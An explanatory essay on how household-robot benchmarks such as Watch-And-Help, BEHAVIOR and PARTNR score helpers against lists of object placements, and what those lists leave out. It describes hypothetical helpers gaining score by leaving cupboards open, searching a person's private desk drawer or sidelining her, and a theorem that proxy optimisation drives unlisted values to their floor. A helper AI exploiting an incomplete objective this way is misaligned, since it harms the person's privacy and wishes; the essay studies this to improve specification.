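# What object-placement goals leave out of what people want from a household helper

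## How a household helper's goal is written down and scored

An object-placement goal describes a household task as a list of where things should be when the task is over, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table, or the leftovers in the fridge. Researchers who build robots and simulated agents for the home like such goals because a program can compare each object's position with the list to check whether the task is done. The list also serves as the helper's goal, and researchers can score the helper by how much sooner everything on the list is in place with its help than without it.

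People who ask for help in the kitchen usually care about more than where the dishes end up. They may also care about the order of the work, what else in the room changes, or what the helper sees along the way. Some would rather lay the table themselves and leave the dishes to the helper. How much of this a placement goal can include depends on how the goal is written. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) defines placement goals precisely and provides a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing helpers.

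### States, trajectories and goal predicates

Watch-And-Help takes place in simulated apartments. A state describes the whole apartment at one moment. The simulator, VirtualHome-Social, stores it as a graph, with a node for each object (its class, such as plate or fridge, and its physical condition) and an edge for each spatial relation between two objects. In each time step, Alice (the person) and Bob (the helper) take one action each, such as grabbing an object, opening a cupboard or walking up to one metre towards something, and the simulator updates the graph. An episode is one run of a task, and its trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions.

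A goal predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false in a given state. ON(plate, dinnertable) is true when a plate is on the dinner table. A number after a colon says how many objects the statement must cover, so the goal

ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1

asks for two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The example comes from Puig and colleagues themselves. To test it a program needs one state and no history: it counts the plates and glasses on the table. Two trajectories that end with the same table therefore pass or fail together, even if Bob took the glass from the nearest cupboard in one of them and emptied three cupboards to find it in the other.

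### The Watch-And-Help task

The task has two stages. In the Watch stage, Bob must infer Alice's goal from a single recording of her doing an activity alone. In the Help stage, they start in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and Bob works with Alice towards the same goal in as few steps as he can. Bob sees the true goals during training but has only the recording during testing.

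Alice is normally a program. She knows her goal but not where every object is, because she can see only the room she is in and can't see inside closed containers. She keeps a probability for each place an unseen object might be, picks the next predicate to work on, plans the actions for it, and replans after every step. When she works alone, she spends much of her time searching, so much of the time Bob can save her is search time.

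Each goal has between 2 and 8 predicates, and in most of the benchmark they all come from one of five household activities.

| Activity | Goal predicates available | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | ON the dinner table: plate, fork, water glass, wine glass | 4 |
| Put away groceries or leftovers | IN the fridge: cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice, wine | 7 |
| Prepare a simple meal | ON the dinner table: coffee pot, cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice, wine | 8 |
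| Wash dishes | IN the dishwasher: plate, fork, water glass, wine glass | 4 |
| Read a book with a snack | HOLD(Alice, book), SIT(Alice, sofa); ON the coffee table: cupcake, pudding, apple, juice, wine | 7 |

Of the 30 predicate types, 28 specify where an object is, and the other two specify what Alice is doing when the episode ends. The activities require less than their names suggest. Preparing a meal means putting food on the table, with no cooking required, and washing dishes means putting them in the dishwasher, without having to switch it on.

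The objects in a predicate are classes rather than particular things, so any plate will do. Alice's planner has to choose particular plates (numbers 12 and 52 in one illustration), but any other pair would also satisfy the goal. Puig and colleagues do allow for taste in one way, by giving different lists to people who set out water glasses and people who set out wine glasses.

Bob likewise represents what Alice wants only as a set of counts. In the baseline goal-inference model, a neural network reads the recording, and 30 classifiers then each output a count for one predicate type. For the running example, a correct answer is a 2, a 1 and twenty-eight zeros. On the 100 test tasks built from single activities, the model reached a precision of 0.85 (the share of its guessed predicates that were right) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of the true predicates that it found). With only the last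 state of the recording as input, these figures fell to 0.79 and 0.75, probably because a snapshot mixes what Alice put somewhere with what was there already. With her actions as input, both rose to 0.99. How Alice carries out a task is therefore useful evidence about her goal, even though the goal specifies only the result.

To make Alice behave like a person at home, Puig and colleagues added rules to her planner that make her close cupboards and other containers when she has finished with them. Her goal doesn't include closing them, and Bob earns no points for doing it.

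### Success, speedup and cumulative reward

An episode ends in success as soon as every predicate in Alice's goal holds, or in failure after 250 steps. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

Speedup compares the length of the episode when Alice works alone, L_Alice, with its length when Bob helps, L_Help:

speedup = L_Alice / L_Help − 1

(The formula as printed in 2020 has L_Bob in the denominator, but the surrounding text makes clear that it means the joint episode.) In an invented example, Alice needs 120 steps to put out the two plates and the wine glass alone and 80 with Bob, so the speedup is 120/80 − 1 = 0.5. A helper who makes no difference scores 0, one who halves the time scores 1, and one who slows Alice down scores below 0.

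The third measure, cumulative reward, combines finishing with finishing early. For an episode of T steps it is

R = Σ (t = 1 to T) [ 𝟙(s^t = s_g) − 0.004 ]

where s^t is the state at step t, s_g is the goal state, and 𝟙 equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. (The list fixes only a few objects, so in practice a great many states match.) Every step costs 0.004, and since the episode stops at the first match, the 1 arrives at most once. A success after T steps is therefore worth 1 − 0.004T, and a failure is worth −0.004 × 250 = −1. In the invented case Alice earns 0.52 alone and 0.68 with Bob. Succeeding on the very last permitted step gives 0, a full point better than just missing it.

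Readers should check the success rate along with any claimed speedup, because a helper can speed up the work on average and still make success less likely. Puig and colleagues had a second test set whose goals mixed predicates from two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. Bob's inference was much worse on this set, with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.64. Alice succeeded in 95.4 percent of these episodes alone, but in only 88.6 percent with the best of the baseline helpers, even though the speedup was a respectable 0.21. Bob shortened the work on average but also caused some tasks to fail that Alice would have finished alone.

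A capable helper with the wrong list can do harm. When the researchers gave a competent planner a random goal, it frequently undid Alice's work, and its goal conflicted with hers in 40 percent of episodes. In one of these, Bob's goal was to put the wine glass in the dishwasher, while Alice wanted it on the dinner table, so they kept moving it back and forth. People who played Alice coped better by finishing the rest of the list first. A Bob who acts at random sometimes speeds Alice up, because each cupboard he opens shows her what is inside. Across the whole test set, his effect was not statistically distinguishable from no help, but the individual cases show that speedup measures only a difference in time, whatever caused it.

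The stopping rule matters for the same reason. The episode ends as soon as the state satisfies the list, and the score is the same even if Bob is still holding a third plate or has left every kitchen cupboard open.

### What became of the form after 2020

Real helpers rarely get to watch the whole task done beforehand. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, Online Watch-And-Help, in which Bob gets no recording and has to work out the goal while Alice is already pursuing it. The benchmark kept the 250-step limit and the speedup formula but dropped the reading activity and its two predicates about Alice, which left only placement goals. It draws from 661 distinct goals: 315 ways to load the dishwasher, 315 ways to stock the fridge, 18 meals, 12 table settings and one combination of snacks.

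Those 12 table settings show how narrow a rule for generating goals can be. Each asks for one to three plates, the same number of forks and the same number of glasses of one kind, on either the kitchen table or the coffee table. The rule can't produce a request for two plates and one wine glass, which would be ordinary if only one of the diners drinks.

Knowing the list helps a great deal on this benchmark. A helper that the researchers told the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, which in a single episode would mean finishing in about 44 percent of the time. The online helper did best among those that had to infer the goal, using a planner that also gives some weight to putting unneeded objects back.

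*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) also treats a goal as a condition on the state, but widens what the condition can mention. It takes 100 activities from a survey of how Americans spend their time and points out that most housework changes more than the position of objects. Food gets hot, cloths get wet and baths get clean. Its definition language, BDDL, therefore has predicates for conditions such as cooked, soaked and stained alongside spatial ones such as "on top of". BDDL also has logical connectives (and, or, not, if, if and only if) and quantifiers, including "for all" and "for at least n", so a goal can require at least two plates and at least one wine glass on the table, none of them stained. "At least" also makes clear that a third plate would not spoil the goal, which the notation ON(plate, dinnertable):2 leaves open.

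In BEHAVIOR, a robot does the whole activity alone, with no counterpart to Alice, and its main score, Q, gives credit for partial completion. The software lists every combination of particular objects that would satisfy the goal, calculates the fraction of true statements in each, and uses the highest fraction as Q. Suppose a kitchen has four plates and two wine glasses, and the goal, ignoring stains, needs two plates and one glass on the table. There are six ways to choose the plates and two ways to choose the glass, so there are twelve combinations of three statements each. With one plate and one glass on the table, the best combinations have two of their three statements true, so Q is 2/3.

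Despite this extra vocabulary, Srivastava and colleagues still define an activity as a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable final states. They see this as an advantage because the benchmark then accepts any sensible solution. A stained plate now fails the test, but the order in which the robot washed, dried and carried the plates still doesn't affect the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the collection to 1,000 activities in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, using the same language. They chose most of the activities by surveying 1,461 people about what they would like robots to do. PARTNR, a newer benchmark for people and robots working together, adds conditions on order to goal statements like these.

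The narrower placement form is still in use. The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) calls Watch-And-Help an early but important benchmark because it tests an agent's understanding of a person by having the two collaborate. More direct evidence comes from *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to infer a person's goal from her actions and tested them on Online Watch-And-Help. Training required no record of people's actual goals. It rewarded the models for proposing goals that would make the observed actions likely, for giving plausible goals more weight than odd ones, and for keeping several possibilities open.

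The best of these models gave Alice a speedup of 19.1 percent (0.191 on the scale above). Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger commercial model, gave 17.7 percent and GPT-5.2 gave 9.4 percent, both without extended reasoning because the helper had to respond in real time. A helper that guessed at random slowed her down by about 2 percent. The test used only 16 episodes, so the gap between the top two means little. The answer format matters more than the ranking for understanding what a helper's goal can express. Each guess consists of one of five task names, a list of object types with counts, and a single target location. What the helper infers has hardly changed since 2020, even though the methods for inferring it have changed almost completely.

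### The assistance game

The assistance game is a more general way to write down a helper's objective. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a tuple (S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P_0, γ). S is the set of states, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of reaching state s′ after those actions in state s. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and θ, a member of Θ, specifies what this particular person wants. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) measures how good those actions in that state are for the person. P_0 is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both players receive the same reward and try to maximize its discounted total, but only the person knows θ. The helper starts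 with the probabilities in P_0 and learns about θ from what the person does.

Watch-And-Help's scoring is a simple special case of this scheme. Let θ be the row of 30 counts, and let the reward be 1 if the state satisfies them and 0 if not, minus 0.004 for the step. The reward then doesn't depend on the actions a_H and a_R. It makes no difference whether Alice or Bob puts down the wine glass, whereas a general R could give a higher reward when Alice does it herself. The 2023 model of Puig and colleagues is a little closer to the general case. Its helper maximises the probability that the state satisfies Alice's goal, given what she has done so far, minus a penalty for the helper's own actions. The helper is uncertain about what Alice wants, but every goal it considers is still a list of objects, counts and places.

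## Checking which wants a list of object placements cannot express

Watch-And-Help's reward depends only on whether the list holds and how many steps have passed, so a designer who gives a helper such a list needs to know which of the person's wants it leaves out. One way to find out is to take runs that score the same and ask her whether they are equally good:

1. Describe a run that the person would be happy with, and note the step at which her list first holds.
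2. Describe another run in which the same list first holds at the same step, but change one other thing.
3. Ask her whether she would mind which of the two happened.
4. If she would, name the kind of fact that differs between them.

The two runs must take equally long. Otherwise her answer might reflect only a dislike of waiting, which the score already includes.

### Four runs with the same score

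In an invented example, Alice wants two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. She would need 100 steps alone but only 60 with Bob. Here are four ways those 60 steps could go.

| Run | What happens | Speedup | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful help | Bob looks in an empty kitchen cupboard, then finds two everyday plates and puts them out. Alice brings the wine glass. | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Heirloom plates | The same, except that Bob brings the plates Alice inherited from her grandmother. | 0.67 | 0.76 |
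| Searched drawer | The same as careful help, except that Bob looks in Alice's desk drawer instead of the cupboard, sees her letters and closes it again. | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Alice pushed aside | Bob gets to everything first, including the glass, and Alice stands and watches. | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The scores match because Alice's time working alone is fixed at 100 steps, so both scores depend only on the first step at which every predicate on the list holds. Every run in which that happens at step 60 gets the same score. There are a great many such runs, since an agent in Watch-And-Help can choose from an average of 167 actions at each step, by Puig and colleagues' count.

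If Alice does mind, the comparison shows what her list lacks. The heirloom run differs from careful help in which particular objects Bob used, the drawer run differs in who learned what, and the last run differs in who acted. Other comparisons show other kinds of missing facts. Bob might carry a plate with his thumb in the middle of it, which is a difference in how he reaches the result. He might put a vase on the floor to make room, which is a difference in what happens to other objects. Or Alice might decide at step 30 that she would rather drink water. Her list is still satisfied at step 60, but by then she no longer wants it to be, so it matters when she wanted it.

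Another check is whether the apartment ends up in the same state in both runs. If it doesn't, a longer or more exact list can distinguish the runs. For example, Alice could specify the everyday plates or add that the vase stays where it is. After the drawer run, though, the drawer is closed and every object is where careful help would have left it, so no extra goal predicate could hold after one of these runs and fail after the other. The same is true of who laid the table and how Bob carried the plates, provided that Alice and Bob also finish in the same places. To express such wants, a designer needs a goal or a reward that depends on more than the final state of the home.

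To measure how strong the want is, we can then ask Alice how many extra steps she would accept to get the run she prefers. If she would wait up to 15 steps longer to keep Bob out of her desk, careful help in 70 steps is better for her than the drawer run in 60. But the careful run has a lower speedup (0.43 against 0.67) and a lower reward (0.72 against 0.76). The score therefore ranks the two runs in the wrong order, and anyone who chooses a helper by its score will choose the one that opens the drawer.

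Comparisons like these have a precedent in research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for the reward functions used to train driving programs. One check takes two trajectories that people agree on how to rank and tests whether the reward function ranks them the same way. Another looks for missing attributes, since outcomes that a reward function leaves out don't affect the reward. Most of the reward functions in the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed failed the ranking test. They also found no earlier research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects.

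Someone with wants of her own has to answer the question in step 3. The program that plays Alice has only its list, and when people played her, Puig and colleagues showed them the exact goals and told them to finish as fast as possible. Those players had no heirlooms or letters in the desk to worry about. In a real home, more than one person may need to answer, because the desk could belong to Alice's flatmate. The audit finds only the differences that someone thinks to describe, so a list that passes may still be missing something.

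### Two cases from the benchmarks

Closed cupboards are one thing people want that the goals in Watch-And-Help leave out. The program that plays Alice closes them anyway, and Puig and colleagues report that this rule brought her behaviour closer to what a real person would do.

Closing a door takes a step, and Alice's time alone includes the steps she spends closing doors. Bob can therefore gain part of his speedup by leaving doors open. In the invented example, if closing three cupboards adds three steps to the joint run, the speedup falls from 0.67 to 0.59. Puig and colleagues trained one part of their learning helpers with a reward that also favors leaving doors open. It gives Bob 2 points whenever a goal predicate comes true, whether through his work or Alice's, and subtracts 0.1 for every step, so closing a cupboard only lowers his total.

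A designer could repair this omission fairly easily by adding a predicate such as CLOSED(cupboard) to the list. An apartment with open cupboards is in a different state from one with closed cupboards, and the simulator already tracks each object's physical state and supports more predicates than the benchmark uses.

*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case, using a language model to simulate the person. Researchers give the model a personality and a set of habits. The model then generates an intention for each hour of the day and divides each intention into tasks that a robot can help with. At 6 pm, one simulated person intends to have fun in the kitchen, making an imaginative dinner and trying new recipes. The model turns this into three tasks: put a can of tuna on the food mixer, put a bottle of mustard on a desk in the living room, and put a fork on the same desk.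 For scoring, these become ON(food, kitchen electricals), ON(food, table) and ON(kitchen items, table).

The robot can satisfy those three relations without anyone cooking, let alone enjoying it. Suppose the same objects end up in the same places in two runs. In one, the person spends a happy hour experimenting with the ingredients, and in the other, the person gives up and orders a pizza. Both runs could pass. Most of the loss occurs before anyone writes a predicate, when the model has to express the intention as three pick-and-place tasks. Replacing "food" with "tuna" would make the relations more exact, but they still wouldn't capture the wish for a playful dinner.

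Ma and colleagues also compared their predicate scores with human judgement. Eight evaluators each reviewed four episodes and decided whether each task the robot had chosen served the person's intention. For the main method, the predicate-based success rate differed from the human one by 0.085 to 0.120 on average, depending on the setting. The success rate given by a language model judge differed by 0.075 to 0.080. Ma and colleagues consider these gaps small enough to support both automatic measures. But the method's predicate-based success rates were only about 0.34 to 0.51, so a gap of 0.1 matters. The check also covered only one episode per setting for each method.

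The evaluators judged which tasks the robot chose, not how it carried them out, so their answers can't show whether people would mind the robot searching a drawer. The language-model judge generally gave higher scores than the predicates did, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the predicates requiring exact matches. This suggests that a list can also have the opposite fault of rejecting help the person would have welcomed.

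An audit should therefore also look for runs that would please the person but fail her list. Suppose the only wine glass in the apartment is cracked, so Bob puts out a tumbler. Alice may be happy with it, but ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1 never comes true, so the episode runs to 250 steps and scores −1 instead of the 0.76 that careful help would have earned.

### How much harm an omission can do

When two runs score the same, Bob has no reason to choose the one Alice prefers. The risk is greater if he can score higher by giving up something she wants. Economists study a similar difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions she can't fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects that problem to rewards for AI systems: an agent that optimises what is easy to measure may pursue outcomes the principal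 doesn't want.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of an objective that leaves something out. A state of the world is a row of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that the person cares about. Her utility U(s) is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that is also continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. Once the resources are fully in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute i also has a floor, b_i, below which it can't fall.

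The person can't describe everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy utility, a stand-in objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the state gradually, with no time limit, and in the long run raises the proxy utility as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have settled.

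The floor may be comfortable, so this alone doesn't show that the person is worse off. A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are possible and give her at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, any change to the world must lead to something impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough. When this holds, then for any u, however low, her utility sinks to u or below as the robot keeps optimising, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the robot could push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while her utility kept returning to a tolerable level.

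In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system moves resources away from diversity and well-being.

The theorems don't apply directly to a placement goal whose only competing term is time. The goal's score doesn't keep rising with the number of plates, because a third plate on the table adds nothing. Bob can keep improving only the number of steps he saves, and he soon reaches a limit because he can walk only a metre per step. The stopping rule also prevents him from optimising further once the listed placements hold.

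The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources fits least well. Sparing the heirlooms takes extra time only if they are closer than the everyday plates. If the everyday plates are closer, Bob will spare the heirlooms just by working as fast as he can, even if he knows nothing about Alice's grandmother.

Let m be the fewest steps in which Alice and Bob can satisfy the list, and m_w the fewest in which they can do so while respecting some unlisted want w. If m_w is greater than m, a Bob who takes the fewest possible steps must violate w, even if this saves only one step and however much Alice cares. For example, suppose the route through her desk drawer takes 60 steps and the best alternative takes 61 (both numbers invented). The rewards are 0.760 and 0.756, so Bob goes through the drawer. If m_w equals m, respecting the want doesn't lower the score, and whether Bob does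 so depends on how his planner chooses between equally fast plans.

The length of the episode also limits how much Alice can lose. The robot in the theorems can keep lowering a neglected attribute forever, but Bob can act for at most 250 steps. The model would fit better if a helper worked through one list after another all day, because time saved on the dinner table would then go to the laundry, and any care taken over one task would delay the next.

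Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when an incomplete proxy does no harm. If the robot leaves every missing attribute unchanged, gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains for the person. In their other approach, she can revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This approach assumes an efficient robot, which gives up a missing attribute only when that helps a listed one. They show that she should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that add the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees an improvement as long as the state stays close to where it started. A designer with more audit findings than she can add to the list can use a similar rule. If time is the scarce resource, she can start with the wants for which Alice would wait longest.

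### The case for keeping the list

The most practical advantage of lists of goal predicates is that a program can check them. Puig and colleagues ran each of the 100 tasks in a test set five times, so testing one helper on one set took 500 episodes. The program returns the same result every time, and another laboratory can reproduce it. Asking a person about every episode would be slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues limited their human check to 32 episodes because of the cost.

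Predicates also leave the helper free to choose how to do the job. Srivastava and colleagues contrast their goal conditions with benchmarks that specify exact positions or a plan to follow. A well-laid table can fail the first kind of benchmark because a plate is a few centimetres out of place, and a helper can fail the second kind for taking a better route.

Knox and colleagues give similar advice, taken from two standard textbooks. They say a reward should measure outcomes and leave open how to achieve them. At least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed went against this advice by rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Someone designing a household helper could make the same mistake by banning Bob from opening drawers because searching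 them usually wastes time. If the glass is in a kitchen drawer, the ban stops him from finding it.

The audit helps avoid this mistake because both runs satisfy the list and take the same time. If Alice still objects to the searched drawer, wasted time can't be the reason. She then wants her letters kept private for its own sake, and a designer can include that without telling Bob how to lay a table.

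Predicates can also express taste, as the separate lists for water glasses and wine glasses show. Srivastava and colleagues provide two definitions for each of their 100 activities, partly because people disagree about what counts as having done a chore, and their language allows any number of further definitions. Whenever two runs in the audit leave the objects in different states, a designer can probably capture the difference by making the list longer or more exact.

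How long the list should be depends partly on how much effort it takes to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an incomplete reward to an incomplete contract. People leave gaps in contracts because it takes effort to foresee and write terms for every circumstance, and because some of the relevant information arrives only later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a perfect specification of rewards is also routinely out of reach, and that researchers should design systems with the remaining gap in mind. If Alice slightly prefers the everyday plates but wouldn't wait one extra step for them, a designer can reasonably leave them off the list. But she would wait 15 steps to keep her letters private, and no list of placements can include that preference.

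## Specifying the order and manner of the work

A placement goal leaves out many preferences about how Bob does the work, such as what he does first, how high he carries a plate or how close he passes to a vase. To test for these preferences, a designer has to record the relevant part of Bob's trajectory.

### An order that the final state doesn't show

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person and a robot must take the candles off the dining table before they bring the plates. Suppose Alice wants the same order, because she doesn't want wax on her plates. Her table starts with two candles and should end with two plates, one wine glass and no candles. It will look the same at the end whether her helper removes the candles before or after bringing the plates.

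To check the order, a program has to carry one fact forward from step to step. A small automaton can do this. It has a few possible memory values and a rule for changing from one to another:

| Memory before the step | On the table after the step | Memory after the step |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | a candle but no plate | waiting |
| waiting | neither candles nor plates | cleared |
| waiting | a plate | broken |
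| cleared | anything | cleared |
| broken | anything | broken |

The memory starts at "waiting". Alice and Bob succeed when everything on the list is in place and the memory is "cleared". If the plates come first, the memory changes to "broken" and stays there, even though the home ends up in the same state.

If we treat the home and the memory together as one larger state, a program can again judge success from a single state. But this creates more states to plan over, because each state of the home can occur with three memory values. Five independent conditions of this kind would need up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations of memory values.

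The rule also has to match what Alice minds. This automaton would let Bob clear the candles, put them back and then bring the plates. If she is worried about wax, a better condition is that a plate and a candle are never on the table at the same time.

### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

Planning researchers have had a common notation for such conditions since 2006. PDDL is the standard language for describing problems in the International Planning Competitions, and its earlier versions tested a plan's goals only in the final state. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added constraints on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Three of them are especially useful for household work:

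- **always φ**: φ holds in every state.
- **sometime-before φ ψ**: whenever φ holds, ψ held in some earlier state.
- **at-most-once φ**: φ holds during no more than one unbroken stretch of the plan.

Sometime-before names the later event first, so it is easy to put the two conditions in the wrong order. Alice's order is "sometime-before (a plate is on the table) (no candle is on the table)", which accepts exactly the same runs as the automaton. Her worry about wax can be written as "always (no plate and candle are on the table together)". She could use at-most-once to stop Bob from picking up the wine glass, putting it down and picking it up again.

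A designer can make each constraint hard, so that a plan that breaks it is invalid, or turn it into a preference with a weight. The planner then minimises a total that includes the weights of the preferences it violates. Suppose Alice would wait up to 15 extra steps to have the candles gone first, and the total is

steps + 15 × (number of violations).

In a hypothetical case, bringing the plates first takes 60 steps and clearing the candles first takes 70. Alice prefers the candles cleared first, so the planner adds a weight of 15 to the plates-first plan. That brings its total to 75, and the planner clears the candles first. If clearing them first took 80 steps, it would bring the plates first. The weight is the number of extra steps Alice would accept to have the candles cleared first.

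Weights are hard to set when a preference should always take priority. Gerevini and Long point out that the preference's weight must then exceed any improvement the planner could make to the rest of the plan's score by violating it, and the designer may not know how large that improvement could be. Watch-And-Help avoids this problem because its episodes last at most 250 steps, so a weight of 250 is enough.

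Small differences in wording also change the number of violations. One preference covering both plates yields one violation if both arrive too early, while a separate preference for each plate yields two. PDDL3 as published in 2006 doesn't measure the degree of a violation. A plate that spends one step beside a candle counts the same as one that spends fifty steps there.

The constraints describe states, so they can't express a requirement for an action that doesn't change the state. For example, Alice may want Bob to wash his hands before he touches the plates, but the constraints can't express this if the simulator doesn't record whether hands are clean. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* instead puts conditions on the sequence of actions, for example that a truck should refuel before it drives.

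### What a reward can express without a memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a reward, which is usually Markov, so it depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can express with such a reward. A designer could specify a task as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state), a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each of these forms, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward captures the task.

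The candle example doesn't require a memory if the reward can depend on actions. The reward can subtract points whenever someone puts a plate on a table that still has a candle on it. If the penalty is large enough and Bob maximises reward, he will clear the candles first.

Some things people want leave no trace in the state. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In an invented household version, Bob serves Alice's two guests one after the other. Alice doesn't mind whether he serves from the left or the right, as long as he does the same for both. The state records which guests have plates but not which side he served them from.

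Let r₂(L) and r₂(R) be the rewards for serving the second guest from the left and from the right. Alice prefers that Bob serve the second guest from the same side as the first, so we need r₂(L) > r₂(R) if he served the first from the left, and r₂(R) > r₂(L) if he served the first from the right. The state is the same in both cases, so r₂ can't satisfy both conditions.

Remembering which side Bob used first solves the problem because the reward can then depend on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes explicit that the limit applies to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. A reward could also depend on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes learning hard. An automaton keeps only the part of the history that Alice cares about. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023)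 instead explores replacing the single number with several rewards. Some multidimensional reward can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a want and a fully described, finite environment, and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But even if a want has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. Someone building a helper for many homes therefore can't assume a reward that works in one kitchen will work in another.

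### How PARTNR scores a whole trajectory

PARTNR contains 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, each with an instruction in everyday English. Some tasks have no constraints. Others specify a spatial relation, such as books standing next to each other, or an order, or include actions that only the person can perform, such as washing dishes. For each task, a short Python program reads the complete sequence of simulator states and decides whether the pair succeeded. The program has three parts:

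- **Propositions** state what must become true, much like the goal predicates of Watch-And-Help. They can include counts and alternatives, such as two of the five plates on either of two tables.
- **Dependencies** state when to check a proposition. If Alice wants a cup moved from the table to the sink and back, the cup is already on the table at the start. A dependency tells the program to look for it there only after it has been in the sink.
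- **Constraints** state how the propositions must become true. They can require an order, require that two propositions involve the same object (fill a cup, then bring that cup) or different objects, or require that a proposition still holds at the end.

If the candles belong on the sideboard, the running example needs three propositions: the candles are on the sideboard, two plates are on the dinner table, and one wine glass is on the dinner table. Under the order constraint, the helper must place the candles before the plates, but it may place the glass at any time. All three propositions must hold at the end.

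Chang and colleagues built this system because BDDL, BEHAVIOR's goal language, cannot evaluate conditions that change over time. They also thought PDDL could not express their tasks in a form that people and language models would find readable. But they cite the original 1998 version, and PDDL3 could already express an order such as candles before plates.

A language model wrote most of the evaluation programs, but only about half were correct at first. The researchers corrected 1,000 by hand and gave the model a relevant corrected program as an example each time it wrote a program, which raised the share of correct programs to 92 percent. A language model also generated the instructions, and about 90 percent of those were sound, so about 83 percent of the tasks had both a sound instruction and a correct program.

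The researchers found wrong orderings in 3 percent of the temporal tasks they checked and 7 percent of the spatial ones. The rate was higher for spatial tasks because the model sometimes attached a relation to the wrong stage. For example, if the instruction is to put a shirt and trousers side by side on the counter and then move them to the dresser, the program may wrongly require them to be side by side in the dresser. People corrected all the tasks in the validation and test sets, so these errors mainly affect training.

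Tasks with a required order were also harder for the helpers. One copy of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, controlled the robot, and another played the person. Together they succeeded in 82 percent of tasks without constraints but only 60 percent of those with a required order. A single agent's success rate fell from 85 to 58 percent, so teamwork can't explain most of the drop. Some of the tasks with a required order also have other constraints, which may account for part of it. Much stronger models have appeared since then, and these results are weak evidence of how well those models keep to an order.

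### PARTNR's results with people

Chang and colleagues also recruited 129 people to do PARTNR tasks by keyboard and mouse, alone or with a partner. The robot partner ran on Llama 3.1 70B or on a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on successful episodes. The speedups below are calculated from the average numbers of steps.

| Partner | Validation steps | Validation speedup | Test steps | Test speedup |
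|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | – | 3,938 | – |
| Another person | 2,370 | 0.29 | 2,668 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,268 | −0.29 | 4,080 | −0.03 |
| Fine-tuned 8B model | 3,443 | −0.12 | 3,403 | 0.16 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that both robot partners made people slower than they were alone, and they say that the test tasks show the same effect. But their own test figures show the opposite for the smaller, fine-tuned model, which slowed people down only on the other set of tasks. On the test tasks, people finished about 535 steps sooner with it than alone, a difference several times larger than the standard errors of the two averages (about 111 and 62 steps). They succeeded slightly less often with it, in 87 percent of tasks compared with 89 percent alone.

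The success rates are all somewhat inflated because participants had up to three attempts at each task and the researchers kept the best one. After a failure, participants were given an explanation, such as having done things in the wrong order. The 93 percent that people achieved alone on the validation tasks is thus not a first-attempt rate. The averages also combine all types of task, so they don't show how well people and robots kept to an order together.

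### Exactly where things should go

Manner includes exactly how the objects are arranged at the end. Alice may want her mugs by the kettle, or the plates where she can reach them without a stool. A longer list of predicates could include such details, but writing one for every object in the kitchen would take a long time.

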